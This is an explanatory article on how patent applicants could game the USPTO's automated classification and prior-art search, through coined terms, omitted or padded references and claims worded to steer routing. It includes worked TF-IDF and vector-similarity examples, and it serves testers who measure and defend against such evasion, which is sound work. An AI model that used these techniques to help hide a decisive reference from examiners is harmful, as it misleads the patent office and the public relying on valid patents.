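# How patent applicants can game automated screening, and how to test and protect it

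## What the software in a patent office does

A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years. To get one, an inventor files a written application with a patent office, where an examiner decides whether the invention qualifies. Patent offices use software to sort applications by subject and to find earlier inventions that resemble the new one. This software relies largely on the text of the application, which the applicant writes. An applicant can therefore choose words that cause the software to put the application in the wrong category, or to miss an earlier document that would lead the examiner to reject it.

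Patent offices want the software because they have so many applications to examine. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners* reported that in spring 2026 the USPTO had about 1.26 million applications pending and nearly 8,800 examiners, and that an application took nearly two and a half years to reach a final decision.

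### From filing to decision

Suppose an inventor files an application for an ice-cream maker with a rotating container that holds a cooling medium. The specification describes the machine and how to make and use it. The claims are numbered sentences that state what the applicant wants exclusive rights to. The first claim might list four elements: a frame, a container that turns on it, a cooling medium inside the container, and a fixed blade that scrapes the frozen cream off the container. The application can also include an abstract, drawings and a list of relevant earlier documents.

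The USPTO first checks that the application is complete. Contractors then classify it by technology, and the office uses the classification to route it to an examiner in a suitable art unit, a group of examiners who specialise in one field. The examiner searches the prior art, meaning everything made public before the application that can show the invention is obvious or not new. Prior art includes older patents, published applications, journal articles, catalogues and websites.

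Two legal tests depend on that search. As Rai (2019) explains in *Machine Learning at the Patent Office*, an invention fails the novelty test if a single earlier document contains every element of the claimed invention. One old patent that shows the frame, the turning container, the cooling medium and the blade would be enough. An invention fails the non-obviousness test if the prior art would have made it obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If the old patent lacks the blade, and a second document describes scraper blades on freezing drums, the examiner may argue that any competent engineer would have combined the two. A single earlier document that is enough to reject the claims is the decisive reference, and the whole search is in a sense an attempt to find it. The examiner also checks that the invention is of a kind the law allows to be patented, and that the application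 describes it clearly.

The examiner reports the result in a letter called an office action. An applicant who receives a rejection can amend the claims or argue against it, which leads to a second review and a final decision. After a final rejection, the applicant can still request further examination or appeal to a board inside the office.

Examiners have about 20 hours on average for all this, and the search can take half of that time. The allowance varies with the technology. GAO gives the example of an examiner who might have 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications. In most of GAO's focus groups, examiners said they often do not complete a thorough search because they lack time. They may well not open a decisive reference that is far down a list of results.

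### Sorting and routing

The first task software can take over is assigning an application its technical categories. USPTO uses the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a tree of subjects it created with the European Patent Office. *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of USPTO's parent, the Commerce Department, follows one branch of the tree down to a machine like the one above. Section A covers human necessities, class A23 the treatment of foods, and subclass A23G the preparation of ice cream. The branch ends at the symbol A23G 9/086, for making ice cream in batches with a rotating container that holds a cooling medium. A single application can carry dozens of symbols. Those that cover something in the claims are marked C* ("C-star"), and USPTO uses them to route the application and to set how many hours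 the examiner gets for it.

USPTO built a classifier, which is software that puts an item into one of several categories, to assign the symbols and add the C* marks, but put only the marking into use. It halted the assignment of symbols because of the tool's performance and technical limits, and in October 2022 it hired a contractor to improve the tool. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an April 2026 USPTO webinar, lists automated classification among the office's long-standing tools without separating the two tasks, so it does not show whether software now assigns the symbols too.

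*USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023), an earlier report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined initial classification when contractors did it. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the two firms had average error rates of 19 and 27 percent, while their contracts allowed at most 10 percent. Examiners are supposed to correct the errors before a patent issues. GAO points out that if they don't, the patent joins the prior art under the wrong heading, and later examiners may miss it. Because misfiled applications are so common, anyone testing for gaming can't infer an applicant's intentions from a single one.

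In October 2020, USPTO began routing applications with an algorithm that compared each application's C*-marked symbols with the applications each examiner had handled before. The algorithm also weighed other factors, such as the application's age. Examiners could challenge a mark they thought was wrong, and a supervisor ruled on the challenge. Some examiners complained that they were getting applications they were not qualified to examine. The office paused the new routing in August 2022 and instead used symbols from an older American classification that it no longer updates. GAO reported in April 2025 that officials were still exploring a replacement.

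Such a formula is a fixed rule if people write down its factors and weights in advance. In a modern classifier, the algorithm usually derives the rule from past examples, called training data. Rai makes this distinction between rules that humans specify and rules that emerge from learning. A tester with a copy of a fixed rule can work out on paper which inputs will trigger it. That is seldom possible with a learned rule, so the tester has to enter altered text and observe the output.

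### Ranking the prior art

A search tool ranks documents by how well they match a query or an application. It does not decide the case or label the application. It typically fails by ranking the decisive reference too low, for example at position 300, rather than by assigning the wrong category as a classifier does.

Boolean search, the older method, follows a fixed rule. It returns only documents that match a query of exact words joined with AND, OR and NOT. A query for "ice cream" AND "rotating" will miss an old patent on a "frozen confection apparatus with a revolving drum". To find it, the examiner has to think of those words as well or search by the patent's classification symbol.

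Learned search is meant to close that gap. Rai describes an early technique, latent semantic analysis, which treats words that often occur together in documents as related in meaning. If "gene" and "encode" often appear together, the method may link them into one concept and then connect documents that use the concept, even where their exact words differ. Newer language models convert a whole passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that acts like a position on a map with many dimensions. Mondaq's *USPTO’s AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants* explains that directions on this map correspond to features such as the field of technology or the function of a part, and that the tool compares the application's vector with those of earlier documents. The revolving drum and the rotating container should be close together on the map, but that depends on what the model learned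 and on the words the applicant used.

The USPTO gives its examiners two tools that search for similar documents. "More Like This Document", in use since October 2021, starts from a document the examiner has already found and returns others like it. According to a USPTO notice, the office trained it on measures of similarity from examiners' past citations, classifications, applications and human ratings. Similarity Search followed in September 2022 and starts from the application itself, using its classification symbols, abstract, specification and claims. It returns a ranked list of US and foreign patent documents. The examiner can give more weight to certain symbols, paragraphs, sentences or single words, and can run the search again when the applicant amends the text.

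The tool lists only patent documents, so journal articles and product catalogues have to come from another search. It also ignores drawings. Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton's *AI Use at the USPTO* describes this as a serious limitation for mechanical and chemical inventions, where a figure often shows what is hard to put into words. FedScoop reported that in May 2026 the USPTO asked vendors about an image-search tool to supplement its text searches. Examiners of design patents, which protect appearance, have had an image-search tool called DesignVision since July 2025.

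Similarity Search began as an option, though the National Law Review reported at one stage that some art units required it. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memorandum of 24 October 2025 from an assistant commissioner for patents about the examiners' manual, made the tool mandatory for every plant application and every utility application, the ordinary kind for machines, processes and materials. Examiners must also record the query and its results in the application's file, and it is not enough to note that they used the tool. If a decisive reference surfaces years later in a lawsuit, an outside reviewer should be able to tell from the file whether the recorded queries had retrieved it.

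How much the tool contributes is much less clear. The National Law Review reports that Jamie Holcombe, then USPTO's chief information officer, said 30 percent of references result from Similarity Search. Hanlon's memorandum does not repeat the figure, which should count as unconfirmed. The figure is also hard to interpret, because it would count a reference that an examiner merely lists the same as one that defeats a claim. The National Law Review says it is uncertain how often the tool produces the main reference behind a rejection. In April 2025, GAO found that USPTO had counted how often examiners used its AI search features (more than 1.3 million queries by September 2023) but had not assessed whether the features helped them find more appropriate prior art. In the office's own surveys from fiscal year 2023, examiners said that the AI tools lengthened their work and were not yet useful.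 The tools may have improved since then.

### Newer tools, and who decides

In March 2026, the USPTO's commissioners promised examiners more tools within weeks, for search and for the steps before examination (Robertson, *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up*, 2026). A pilot programme that began in October 2025 had already sent some applicants up to ten ranked documents before examination (IPWatchdog, *The USPTO’s AI Agenda*, 2026).

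Generative AI, which writes text, came later than search. Snell & Wilmer report that at the time of the April webinar, the office did not yet permit examiners to use it for official examination. FedScoop's *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* reports that by 23 September a summarising tool had produced more than 100,000 summaries of applications for examiners, and a general language model called Scout had about 7,000 users. The April restriction therefore no longer describes all of the office's practice, though FedScoop does not report a formal rule change. The office was still only considering software that drafts office actions. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) quotes the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, as saying in October that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year. An agent is a program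 that carries out a series of steps on its own. Like a summarising tool, it would put another layer of software between the applicant's words and the examiner.

USPTO has consistently said that examiners make the decisions. It wrote in 2025 that they keep discretion over whether to apply Similarity Search results. MeriTalk's *AI is a ‘Supportive Assistant’ for Patent Examiners, Official Says* reports that Deborah Stephens, the office's chief information officer, said in a September 2026 talk that "the examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant". Junior examiners also need a senior colleague's approval before an office action goes out.

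This human check catches irrelevant documents better than missing ones. An examiner can discard an irrelevant document at the top of the list in a minute, without harm to the applicant, but cannot weigh a document that never came up and may have no sign that anything is missing. The office's own controls did not clearly cover missing documents either. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in 2025 that USPTO had no risk-management plan specific to AI and relied on an approval process that concentrates on cybersecurity and privacy. Such a process would probably miss an applicant's use of unusual words, because it involves no security breach or data leak.

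### Gaming and adversarial examples

Gaming means changing what an automated system reads to get a better decision, without changing the thing being judged. For example, a job-seeker might copy phrases from a job advertisement into a CV so that the employer's screening software will pass it, even though the job-seeker's skills haven't changed.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. For example, a person can easily read "fr3e pr1ze" in a junk e-mail, but a spam filter trained on normal spelling may let it through.

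Gaming and adversarial examples overlap, but a researcher who misspells words to test a filter makes adversarial examples without gaming anyone, and the CV trick can game a fixed rule that counts keywords. In a patent application, gaming would mean describing the same ice-cream maker in words that keep the decisive reference out of the examiner's results. An inventor can also do this by accident, by writing badly or using another trade's vocabulary.

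In 2020 researchers at the University of Maryland and Harvard published a study of what happens when an application lacks the information needed to find the right prior art, whether by design or not. They call this input incompleteness. The study covers a patent search tool and its users, not trademarks.

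## List what a patent applicant can change and what it gains

An applicant makes four choices that have honest uses but can also leave an application without the information an examiner needs. The applicant names the parts of the invention, decides which known documents to disclose and what else to list with them, and words the claims, which influence which group of examiners receives the application.

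The changes an applicant can make affect different targets. The search tool and the classifier process the applicant's words and claims. The list of references mainly reaches the examiner, who has to catch whatever the software misses.

The broadest figures on such applications come from GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Search Capabilities and Better Monitor Examiners' Work* (2016), which surveyed a random sample of 3,336 examiners, 80 percent of whom replied. Respondents reported how often they had seen applications with certain features in the past quarter, and whether each feature made it harder to finish a thorough search in the time allowed.

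| Feature of the application | Examiners who met it at least sometimes | Examiners who said it makes the search harder |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstandard use of technical terms | 80% | 81% |
| Terms the specification does not define well | 87% | 82% |
| Excessive number of references from the applicant | 82% | 64% |
| Irrelevant references from the applicant | 88% | 57% |
| Application classified in the wrong field | 75% | 76% |

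The margins of error are up to six percentage points, and the figures for terms are sums of rounded numbers. GAO's *Survey of Patent Examiners* had no questions about applicants' motives or about text misleading software. The examiners were also describing searches from several years before Similarity Search, when they relied mainly on keywords and classification symbols. The table therefore shows that these features are common and that examiners find them a nuisance, but not how many applicants use them on purpose.

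### Coining or redefining words

The applicant with the ice-cream maker could call its rotating container a "frigorotor". A Boolean search for that word will find none of the older patents on revolving drums, and the examiner first has to work out what a frigorotor is.

USPTO tells examiners to look for every ground of rejection in their first review, so they may have to guess what an unclear term means and search on that guess. GAO notes that an examiner who misunderstands the claims may choose poor keywords and miss relevant documents. A machine-learning search tool may infer the meaning from the surrounding text, but a tester has to check how reliably it does so.

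A redefined word can be harder to notice than an invented one. A search for "frigorotor" returns nothing, which is at least a warning sign. If the applicant calls the container a "carriage", the search returns a full page of documents about carriages, and a hurried examiner may conclude that there is nothing relevant in the field.

US law allows both. Section 112 of the Patent Act (35 U.S.C. § 112) requires a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" and claims that distinctly point out the invention, but it does not require applicants to use their field's usual terms. Patent lawyers say that applicants may be their own lexicographers, meaning that they may define their own terms.

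*Thorner v. Sony Computer Entertainment America* (2012), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, is a leading case on the limits of the rule. The patent covered a vibrating game controller with parts "attached to" a pad, which the trial court took to mean attached to the outside. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the patent didn't give "attached" that special meaning, and in ordinary use a part can be attached to the inside or the outside. An applicant who wants a word to have a special meaning has to define it clearly and show an intention to depart from the ordinary one. Otherwise the word keeps the meaning it would have for a skilled person who has read the whole patent.

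The rule does not save a claim from prior art, because the novelty test depends on what a term means. If the specification defines a frigorotor as a rotating container that holds a cooling medium, an old patent on such a container still counts against the claim, whatever its inventor called it. But a keyword search depends on the applicant's wording, so an invented term can make the old patent much harder to find.

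In a companion 2016 report on patent quality, GAO noted that USPTO also did not require applicants to define their key terms. An examiner can reject a claim as unclear if nobody can tell what it covers, but applicants still have plenty of room to use terms that are merely awkward.

Unusual vocabulary is so common in patents that it reveals little about any one applicant. In *Quantifying the Challenges in Parsing Patent Claims* (2010), Verberne and colleagues reported an overlap of under 2 percent between two-word terms in patents and those in general text. For example, "cooling" and "medium" are everyday words, but "cooling medium" is rare outside engineering. *Constructing a broad-coverage lexicon for text mining in the patent domain*, a related paper by Oostdijk, Verberne and Koster, argues that software for patents needs a word list covering technical terms as well as general English.

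The 2 percent figure explains why a model trained only on newspapers would struggle with patents, but it doesn't measure evasion. An honest repair manual would probably share few two-word terms with a newspaper too. To detect an odd choice of words, a tester would have to compare the application with other texts from the same technical field and period.

Applicants can have innocent reasons for using odd terms. Of the 18 outside experts GAO interviewed, one said technologies often have no standard terms, and four said the problem was worst in software. Many applications are also translations. One examiner complained that "translation quality is often poor, and claims routinely contain non-standard industry terms." The same examiner said these terms cause trouble again after publication, because later examiners can't anticipate which synonyms to search for. For example, an examiner reviewing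 an application for a revolving drum would have trouble finding an earlier patent that called it a frigorotor.

The University of Maryland and Harvard researchers mention coined hyphenated words as a possible device of this kind, but they did not test them.

### Leaving out known prior art

An applicant may already know of the old patent on the revolving drum. US regulations (37 C.F.R. § 1.56) give everyone involved in filing and pursuing an application a duty of candour, which includes disclosing any information they know of that matters to whether the invention deserves a patent. The duty does not require them to search for such information.

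Leaving the old patent off the list removes one way the examiner could find it. An examiner who had the patent could read it, use its terms in a Boolean search, or use it as the starting point for "More Like This Document". The omission does not directly change a Similarity Search query, because the tool does not take the list as input.

An applicant can also leave descriptions of earlier machines out of the specification. Many applications describe such machines before they explain what is new. A sentence such as "known machines use a revolving drum filled with brine" would give the search tool words that appear in the old patent. Without that sentence, the tool has less to match.

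Researchers have tried to study omissions through citations, the earlier documents listed on a patent. Since 2001, US patents have shown which citations the examiner added. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had added two thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of the citations on 40 percent of patents. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, extended the work to every US patent granted from 2001 to 2003. They also found that applicants supplied only a minority of the citations, and reported that citation practice varied widely between firms.

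These numbers show how much prior art examiners have to find themselves, which makes the search depend heavily on their tools. They aren't evidence that applicants hid anything, since an inventor who never searched has nothing to disclose, and an examiner may cite a document that became relevant only after the applicant amended the claims. Some citations credited to examiners also began as suggestions from the applicant.

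Lampe (2012), in *Strategic Citation*, estimated that applicants withhold between 21 and 33 percent of relevant citations. The rate varied with the size of a firm's patent portfolio and with signs of a patent's value. Firms were significantly less likely to withhold a citation when they applied for chemical and drug patents. Lampe checked other explanations and concluded that the results were not due to the inventor's or attorney's familiarity with the relevant documents, differences between examiners, or the inventor's nationality.

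Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2021) reject that conclusion in *Strategic Citation*, a reassessment published in the same journal, the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. They argue that Lampe's design does not fit the way applicants and the office normally work, or legal standards, including how courts identify deliberate withholding. They assembled more comprehensive data and found no evidence that applicants withhold citations.

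The dispute depends on what the applicant knew, and citation records are poor evidence of that. A company with thousands of patents may have cited the revolving drum years ago, in an application that another attorney handled for another division. The people behind today's application may not have known of it, or may not have thought it relevant to these claims. They may also have left it out because a better reference on the list already covered everything useful in it.

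Lampe's 21 to 33 percent is therefore not a settled base rate for deliberate omission, but the reassessment doesn't prove that nobody withholds prior art. GAO's survey can't settle the matter either. It included a question about applications that arrive with no list of references, but an examiner can't tell from a missing list whether the applicant had anything to put on it.

### Adding irrelevant references

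The applicant can instead disclose the old patent among 149 other documents. This formally complies with the duty to disclose, and the applicant can point to the list if anyone later asks. For a dishonest applicant, this could be safer than leaving the patent out.

Submitting a long list of references works because examiners are short of time. At two minutes per document, a list of 150 would take five hours, about half the time an examiner can typically spend on the search. Two minutes is also very little for a patent with 30 pages of description. According to GAO, applicants generally don't have to explain why a reference is relevant or which part of it to read. One examiner told GAO that they often received long lists in which only a handful of documents mattered.

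In GAO's survey, 32 percent of examiners said they often or always encountered what they considered an excessive number of references, and another 50 percent said they sometimes did. Examiners objected to length and irrelevance, not to disclosure itself, and 87 percent said the list made the search easier when the references were relevant.

*Patent citations reexamined* (Kuhn, Younge and Marco, 2020) showed that a small minority of applications had come to generate a large majority of citations. It traces 46.8 percent of references in recent years to the fewer than 5 percent of patents that cited more than 100 documents each. This is compatible with Alcácer and Gittelman's finding that examiners add most citations on the average patent, because an average over patents gives a patent with four references the same weight as one with 400.

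Kuhn and his co-authors also compared the text of patents with that of the documents they cite, and found that the average similarity had fallen considerably. This could mean that applicants were padding their lists, or just that they were nervous. A lawyer who is unsure whether a document matters has good reason to include it, since leaving it out could put the patent at risk. The lawyer may also be passing on the results of a foreign patent office's search, or the references from a dozen related applications.

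Padding the reference list uses up the examiner's attention but does not change Similarity Search's ranking, because Similarity Search does not read the list. Padding is therefore not always gaming in the sense used here. It would become gaming of the software if the office built a tool that used an applicant's references to decide what to retrieve, or one that summarised the list and dropped most of it. Padding can already affect retrieval if an examiner picks a poor reference from the list and runs "More Like This Document" on it.

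A test that measures only the search tool will miss this effect. Even if the decisive reference ranks third in the results, the examiner may not read it because they spent their time on the applicant's list.

### Wording claims for a more lenient group of examiners

Suppose the claims for the ice-cream maker mostly describe a rotating drum that carries heat away from a liquid, and barely mention frozen cream. A contractor or a classifier could then treat heat exchange as the main subject, and the application might go to examiners who know refrigeration equipment well but have never searched the ice-cream patents in A23G 9. Similarity Search also uses the classification symbols, so a wrong symbol can distort its ranking of results as well as the routing of the application.

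Forty-four percent of examiners said that misrouting made the search *much* more difficult, the largest share for any feature in the table above. Examiners can ask to transfer an application, but some told GAO that this is hard to do. Only 2 of the 18 outside experts raised the subject, perhaps because misrouting is easier to see from inside the office.

Very little of this has to be the applicant's doing, since the classification contractors often made mistakes themselves. But groups of examiners differ in ways that an applicant might exploit. In GAO's survey, 60 percent of examiners in mechanical engineering said the quantity of prior art made a thorough search harder, compared with 30 percent in computer networks. In mechanical engineering, 37 percent said they had much less time than they needed, compared with 20 percent in biotechnology and organic chemistry. An application can get through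 more easily because the examiners are lenient, or because they are overworked and unfamiliar with the subject.

The Supreme Court gave some applicants a strong motive to care about this in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), when it held that merely carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make a claim eligible for a patent. The invention was a way to reduce the risk that one side of a financial transaction would fail to pay. The decision threatened many patents on business methods. GAO surveyed examiners in that field as a separate group, citing recent legislation and court decisions.

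After *Alice*, an applicant with payment software had reason to avoid the business-method examiners. The applicant might reword a claim to "checking a buyer's account before releasing a payment" as "authenticating a node before releasing a data packet". If the steps are the same and the new words cover the same activity, the rewording mainly changes which examiners are likely to get the application.

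Software can help an applicant choose such words. *Automation and Predictive Analytics in Patent Prosecution* (Ebrahim, 2019) describes tools that learn from past examination records and advise applicants on how to proceed. Ebrahim argues that these tools widen the information gap between applicants and examiners, because private firms can spend more on them than the patent office can. He bases this on an economic model in which the examiner estimates an invention's merit from the applicant's signals. In that model, predictive tools shift the examiner's estimate, but automated drafting alone does not. He does not count how many applicants used such tools to reach a particular art unit.

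Some evidence links an application's wording to its outcome. In *Gendered Words and Patent Grant Rates*, Gerhardt, Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict which applications the office would grant, using about 270,000 applications filed between 2013 and 2020, each with a single US inventor. The classifier was right more than 60 percent of the time. Its predictions depended more on vocabulary diversity, word length and sentence length than on subject keywords or the inventor's gender.

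That correlation could have ordinary explanations. Experienced attorneys may write differently and also pick better inventions to file. Some fields use longer words and have lower grant rates. The result does not show that the same application would have fared better in different prose, let alone that anyone chose the prose to mislead a routing system.

To look for steering directly, a researcher could take firms that filed both before and after *Alice* in June 2014 and compare how their claims changed with how claims changed in a field the decision barely touched. The researcher would then check whether the new wording altered the assigned art unit and whether it altered what the claims covered. The routing rule stayed the same for well over a year after the decision. Although USPTO adopted the Cooperative Patent Classification in January 2015, GAO reports that the office was still routing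 applications by the older American system in March 2016.

A shift in wording would still need careful interpretation. Many inventions belong in more than one field, and an attorney may accurately describe payment software as network security. Another may respond to *Alice* by claiming a particular method of encryption instead of encryption in general. That narrower claim gives up coverage, since competitors remain free to use other methods.

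### The line between drafting and gaming

The encryption example suggests that the line between ordinary drafting and gaming depends on whether the applicant changes what the examiner is judging. Narrowing a claim does change it, so that is ordinary drafting even if the applicant's sole aim was to get past the office. Swapping "payment" for "data packet", and defining the new term to cover the same payments, leaves the examiner judging the same thing.

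Broad claims belong in the same category. In GAO's survey, 87 percent of examiners said they often or always encountered broadly worded claims, and 57 percent said such claims made the search harder. But a claim to "any rotating cold surface" covers more than a claim to a rotating container with a cooling medium, so more prior art can defeat it. Ebrahim describes patent examination as a negotiation in which applicants typically begin by asking for the broadest scope they can. The office may dislike this, but the dispute is about what the applicant should own, and the examiner can see how broad the claim is by reading it.

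Even when it is clear that an applicant has changed only the wording, its purpose still matters, and the text of a single application seldom shows it. Other documents may help, such as a sales brochure in which the same company calls its frigorotor a "rotating drum", or several earlier applications in which it used the ordinary term. The company may still have had an innocent reason for the change, such as a new attorney or a new product line.

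Existing research has not measured gaming aimed at software. Verberne and colleagues compared vocabularies, Alcácer and Gittelman counted who added citations, Lampe estimated how many were missing, and GAO collected examiners' opinions. A tester can avoid part of the difficulty by measuring effects first, for example by replacing "frigorotor" with its definition and seeing how far the old patent moves up the results. The size of that move matters to the office whether the applicant chose the word to evade the search or just likes inventing words.

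### What the applicant stands to gain

Some arithmetic shows when unusual wording would pay. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Assume that a decisive reference exists. If the examiner finds it, the applicant gets nothing. If the examiner misses it, the applicant gets a patent worth *V*. A challenger may find the reference later, with probability *q*, and the applicant then loses an amount *C*, made up of the patent's remaining value and the legal costs. If *m* is the chance that the examiner misses the reference, the applicant can expect

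*m* × (*V* − *q* × *C*).

An honest applicant has some chance of a lucky miss too, because no search is perfect. What matters for gaming is the increase in that chance. Call it *d*, and let *k* be the cost of rewriting the application. The gain from gaming is then

*d* × (*V* − *q* × *C*) − *k*.

Suppose plain wording gives a 30 percent chance of a miss and coined words raise it to 40 percent, so *d* is 0.10. The rewriting costs $2,000.

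| | Value of patent (*V*) | Chance of losing it later (*q*) | Cost of losing it (*C*) | Gain from gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor patent | $5,000 | 0 | – | −$1,500 |
| Useful patent | $500,000 | 5% | $800,000 | $44,000 |
| Very valuable patent | $20 million | 40% | $25 million | $998,000 |

The later risk lowers the value of the useful patent by $40,000 (5 percent of $800,000), leaving $460,000. A tenth of this is $46,000, and the rewriting costs $2,000.

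Most patents resemble the first row. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* cites Schankerman's 1998 estimates that most patents have very little private value and a few have a great deal. The incentive to game is therefore probably concentrated in a small share of applications, and a random sample of a few hundred could easily include none of those applications.

The chance of losing a patent later is hard to estimate. GAO counted 719 patents that the office's appeal board wholly or partly invalidated over prior art between September 2012 and February 2016, in the main type of proceeding for such challenges. The office granted about 300,000 patents in 2014. So the risk looks tiny for a patent picked at random, even allowing for court challenges, which GAO's count leaves out. It is much higher for a patent that a competitor has paid to attack, and competitors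 don't pay to attack patents that nobody uses. It should be even higher if a decisive reference exists that nobody has found yet. For these reasons, the most valuable patent in the example has a 40 percent chance of failing.

The gain also depends on what the applicant knows. An inventor who has never searched the prior art does not know whether there is anything to hide. If the chance that a decisive reference exists is only 30 percent, the expected gain on the useful patent falls from $44,000 to $11,800, because the applicant pays for the rewriting either way. An applicant who already has the old patent does not have this doubt, and so has the most to gain from both leaving it out and renaming the drum. Odd wording may also provoke an objection that the claims are unclear, which adds delay and fees.

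Better search software reduces *d*. If coined words raised the chance of a miss by one percentage point instead of ten, the gain on the useful patent would drop to $2,600, and it would disappear below about 0.4 points. For the very valuable patent, the rewriting would still be profitable at 0.02 points, an effect too small for any realistic test to detect. Deterring applicants for patents of that kind has to depend more on the risk of a later challenge. At an 80 percent chance of losing, the expected loss equals the patent's whole value, and the applicant is worse off by the cost of the rewriting.

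## Test how the software reads altered words

A tester can measure *d*, the extra chance of a miss that unusual wording gives an applicant. Its size depends on how the search tool converts text into a form it can compare. A tool that handles misspellings easily may still fail on an invented word.

### Splitting text into words

A search tool first splits every document into tokens, the units it will compare, which are usually words. It keeps an index that lists the documents containing each token. It also splits each query into tokens and looks for them in the index. *Tokens and Terms*, a textbook chapter on search, gives a simple rule that treats each unbroken run of letters and digits as a token and turns capitals into lower case.

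Hyphens don't fit such a rule well. An online textbook from the Stanford NLP Group notes that English uses them within single words ("co-education"), in names ("Hewlett-Packard") and in strings of words that a reader would prefer to separate.

Suppose the applicant with the ice-cream maker writes "rotating-drum". A tool that splits words at the hyphen stores "rotating" and "drum", so the hyphen makes no difference. A tool that joins the parts stores "rotatingdrum", and one that keeps the hyphen stores "rotating-drum". Neither of these matches older patents that say "rotating drum". But if the older patents say "icebox" and the applicant writes "ice-box", splitting loses the match that joining would find.

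Patent databases handle hyphens differently. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office keeps hyphens and slashes in its index. In *Cannot use dash (hyphen) in keyword search*, a thread on the European Patent Office's support forum, a user could not find a patent with "LONG-ACTING" in its title, even after trying ten versions of the query, some with a wildcard in place of the hyphen. The support team suggested typing a space instead, which worked. Apparently the index had split the term while the query kept it whole. A tester can find such a mismatch in a few minutes by taking a hyphenated term from a known patent's title and searching for it with the hyphen, with a space and with neither.

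### Weighting words by how rare they are

Patent Public Search, which gives the public access to search tools that examiners use, works in two steps. According to USPTO's *Patent public search FAQs*, it applies a Boolean filter and then scores the remaining documents by TF-IDF, short for term frequency and inverse document frequency. A document scores highly if it often contains the words of the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. In its plainest form, the score is the sum, over all the words in the query, of

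*tf* × ln(*N* / *df*),

where *tf* is the number of times the word appears in the document, *N* is the number of documents in the collection, and *df* is the number of documents that contain the word.

Take a collection of three invented documents, in which A is the decisive reference:

- A: "A rotating drum freezes cream, and a blade scrapes the drum."
- B: "A rotating blade slices frozen meat."
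- C: "A tank chills cream until a pump moves the cream."

"Drum" appears in one of the three documents, so its weight is ln(3/1), or 1.099. "Rotating" and "cream" each appear in two, so each has a weight of ln(3/2), or 0.405. For the query "rotating drum cream", document A scores 0.405 + 2 × 1.099 + 0.405, or about 3.01. The table compares this with the results when the examiner copies other names for the drum from the application.

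| Query | Documents with every word | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotating drum cream | A | 3.01 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| rotating-drum cream (tool splits at the hyphen) | A | 3.01 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| rotating-drum cream (tool joins the parts or keeps the hyphen) | none | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| frigorotor cream | none | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |

With the invented word, exact matching returns nothing. Frequency weighting returns a normal-looking list, but document C, which describes a tank, now ranks above the decisive reference. In a collection of millions, thousands of documents about cream could also rank above it.

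"Drum" contributed 2.20 of document A's 3.01 points because it was the rarest word in the query. An applicant therefore gains most from changing rare words, which are also the words that help an examiner most.

Much research on search uses BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF. It replaces *tf* in the formula with

*tf* × (*k* + 1) / (*tf* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*avg)),

where *L* is the length of the document, *L*avg is the average length, and *k* and *b* are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. (BM25 also calculates rarity slightly differently.) The change keeps long or repetitive documents from winning too easily. In a document of average length, a word that appears ten times counts only about twice as much as a word that appears once. None of this helps with "frigorotor", because its *tf* is zero in every older document.

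### Repairing a spelling and repairing a vocabulary

A single rule can fix the hyphen problem. Microsoft advises developers to split words at hyphens when they build the index, and to search for both the split and the joined form when a query contains a hyphen. For the query "data-base", the software then looks for "data" plus "base" and also for "database". With that rule, document A goes back to 3.01 in the third row of the table.

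Misspellings take only a little more work. A nine-letter word such as "container" has about 500 variants with one letter added, missing, wrong or swapped with its neighbour. A computer can check all of them against a word list almost instantly. The USPTO's public tool has similar options for plurals and British spellings, so "color" also finds "colour". These options are on by default in the advanced version and off in the basic version, so a tester has to record the settings along with the query.

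Spelling rules can't match "frigorotor" to "drum", so somebody has to read the definition in the application and add the pair to a list of synonyms. This fixes the search for only one word, after the office has noticed it, and the next applicant can easily invent another.

### What vector search changes

Vector search can sometimes cope with a new word, because the language model behind it cuts unfamiliar words into word pieces, which are short strings of letters found in its training text. One model might cut "frigorotor" into "frigo" and "rotor", a good hint that the word refers to something cold that rotates. Another might cut it into "fri", "gor" and "otor", which mean very little.

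The model gives each piece a vector, adjusts each vector to fit the surrounding words, and combines them into one vector for the whole passage. The tool then usually compares passages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

An example with two-number vectors shows how a new word can change similarity scores. Suppose the first number stands for cold and the second for rotation. Document A, with its freezing drum, is at (0.8, 0.6), and document C, with its chilled tank, is at (0.9, 0.1). An application with plain wording is also at (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity is 1.00 to A and 0.86 to C. If the applicant writes "frigorotor" instead, the application's vector may still capture the cold from the context but lose some of the rotation, moving to (0.9, 0.4). Its similarity is then 0.97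 to A and 0.95 to C.

Unlike word matching, the model still ranks Document A first, but A's lead has shrunk from 0.14 to 0.02, and in a full patent collection many documents could score within that gap. Calling the drum a "carriage" could distort the ranking more, because the model may place the application closer to documents about vehicles.

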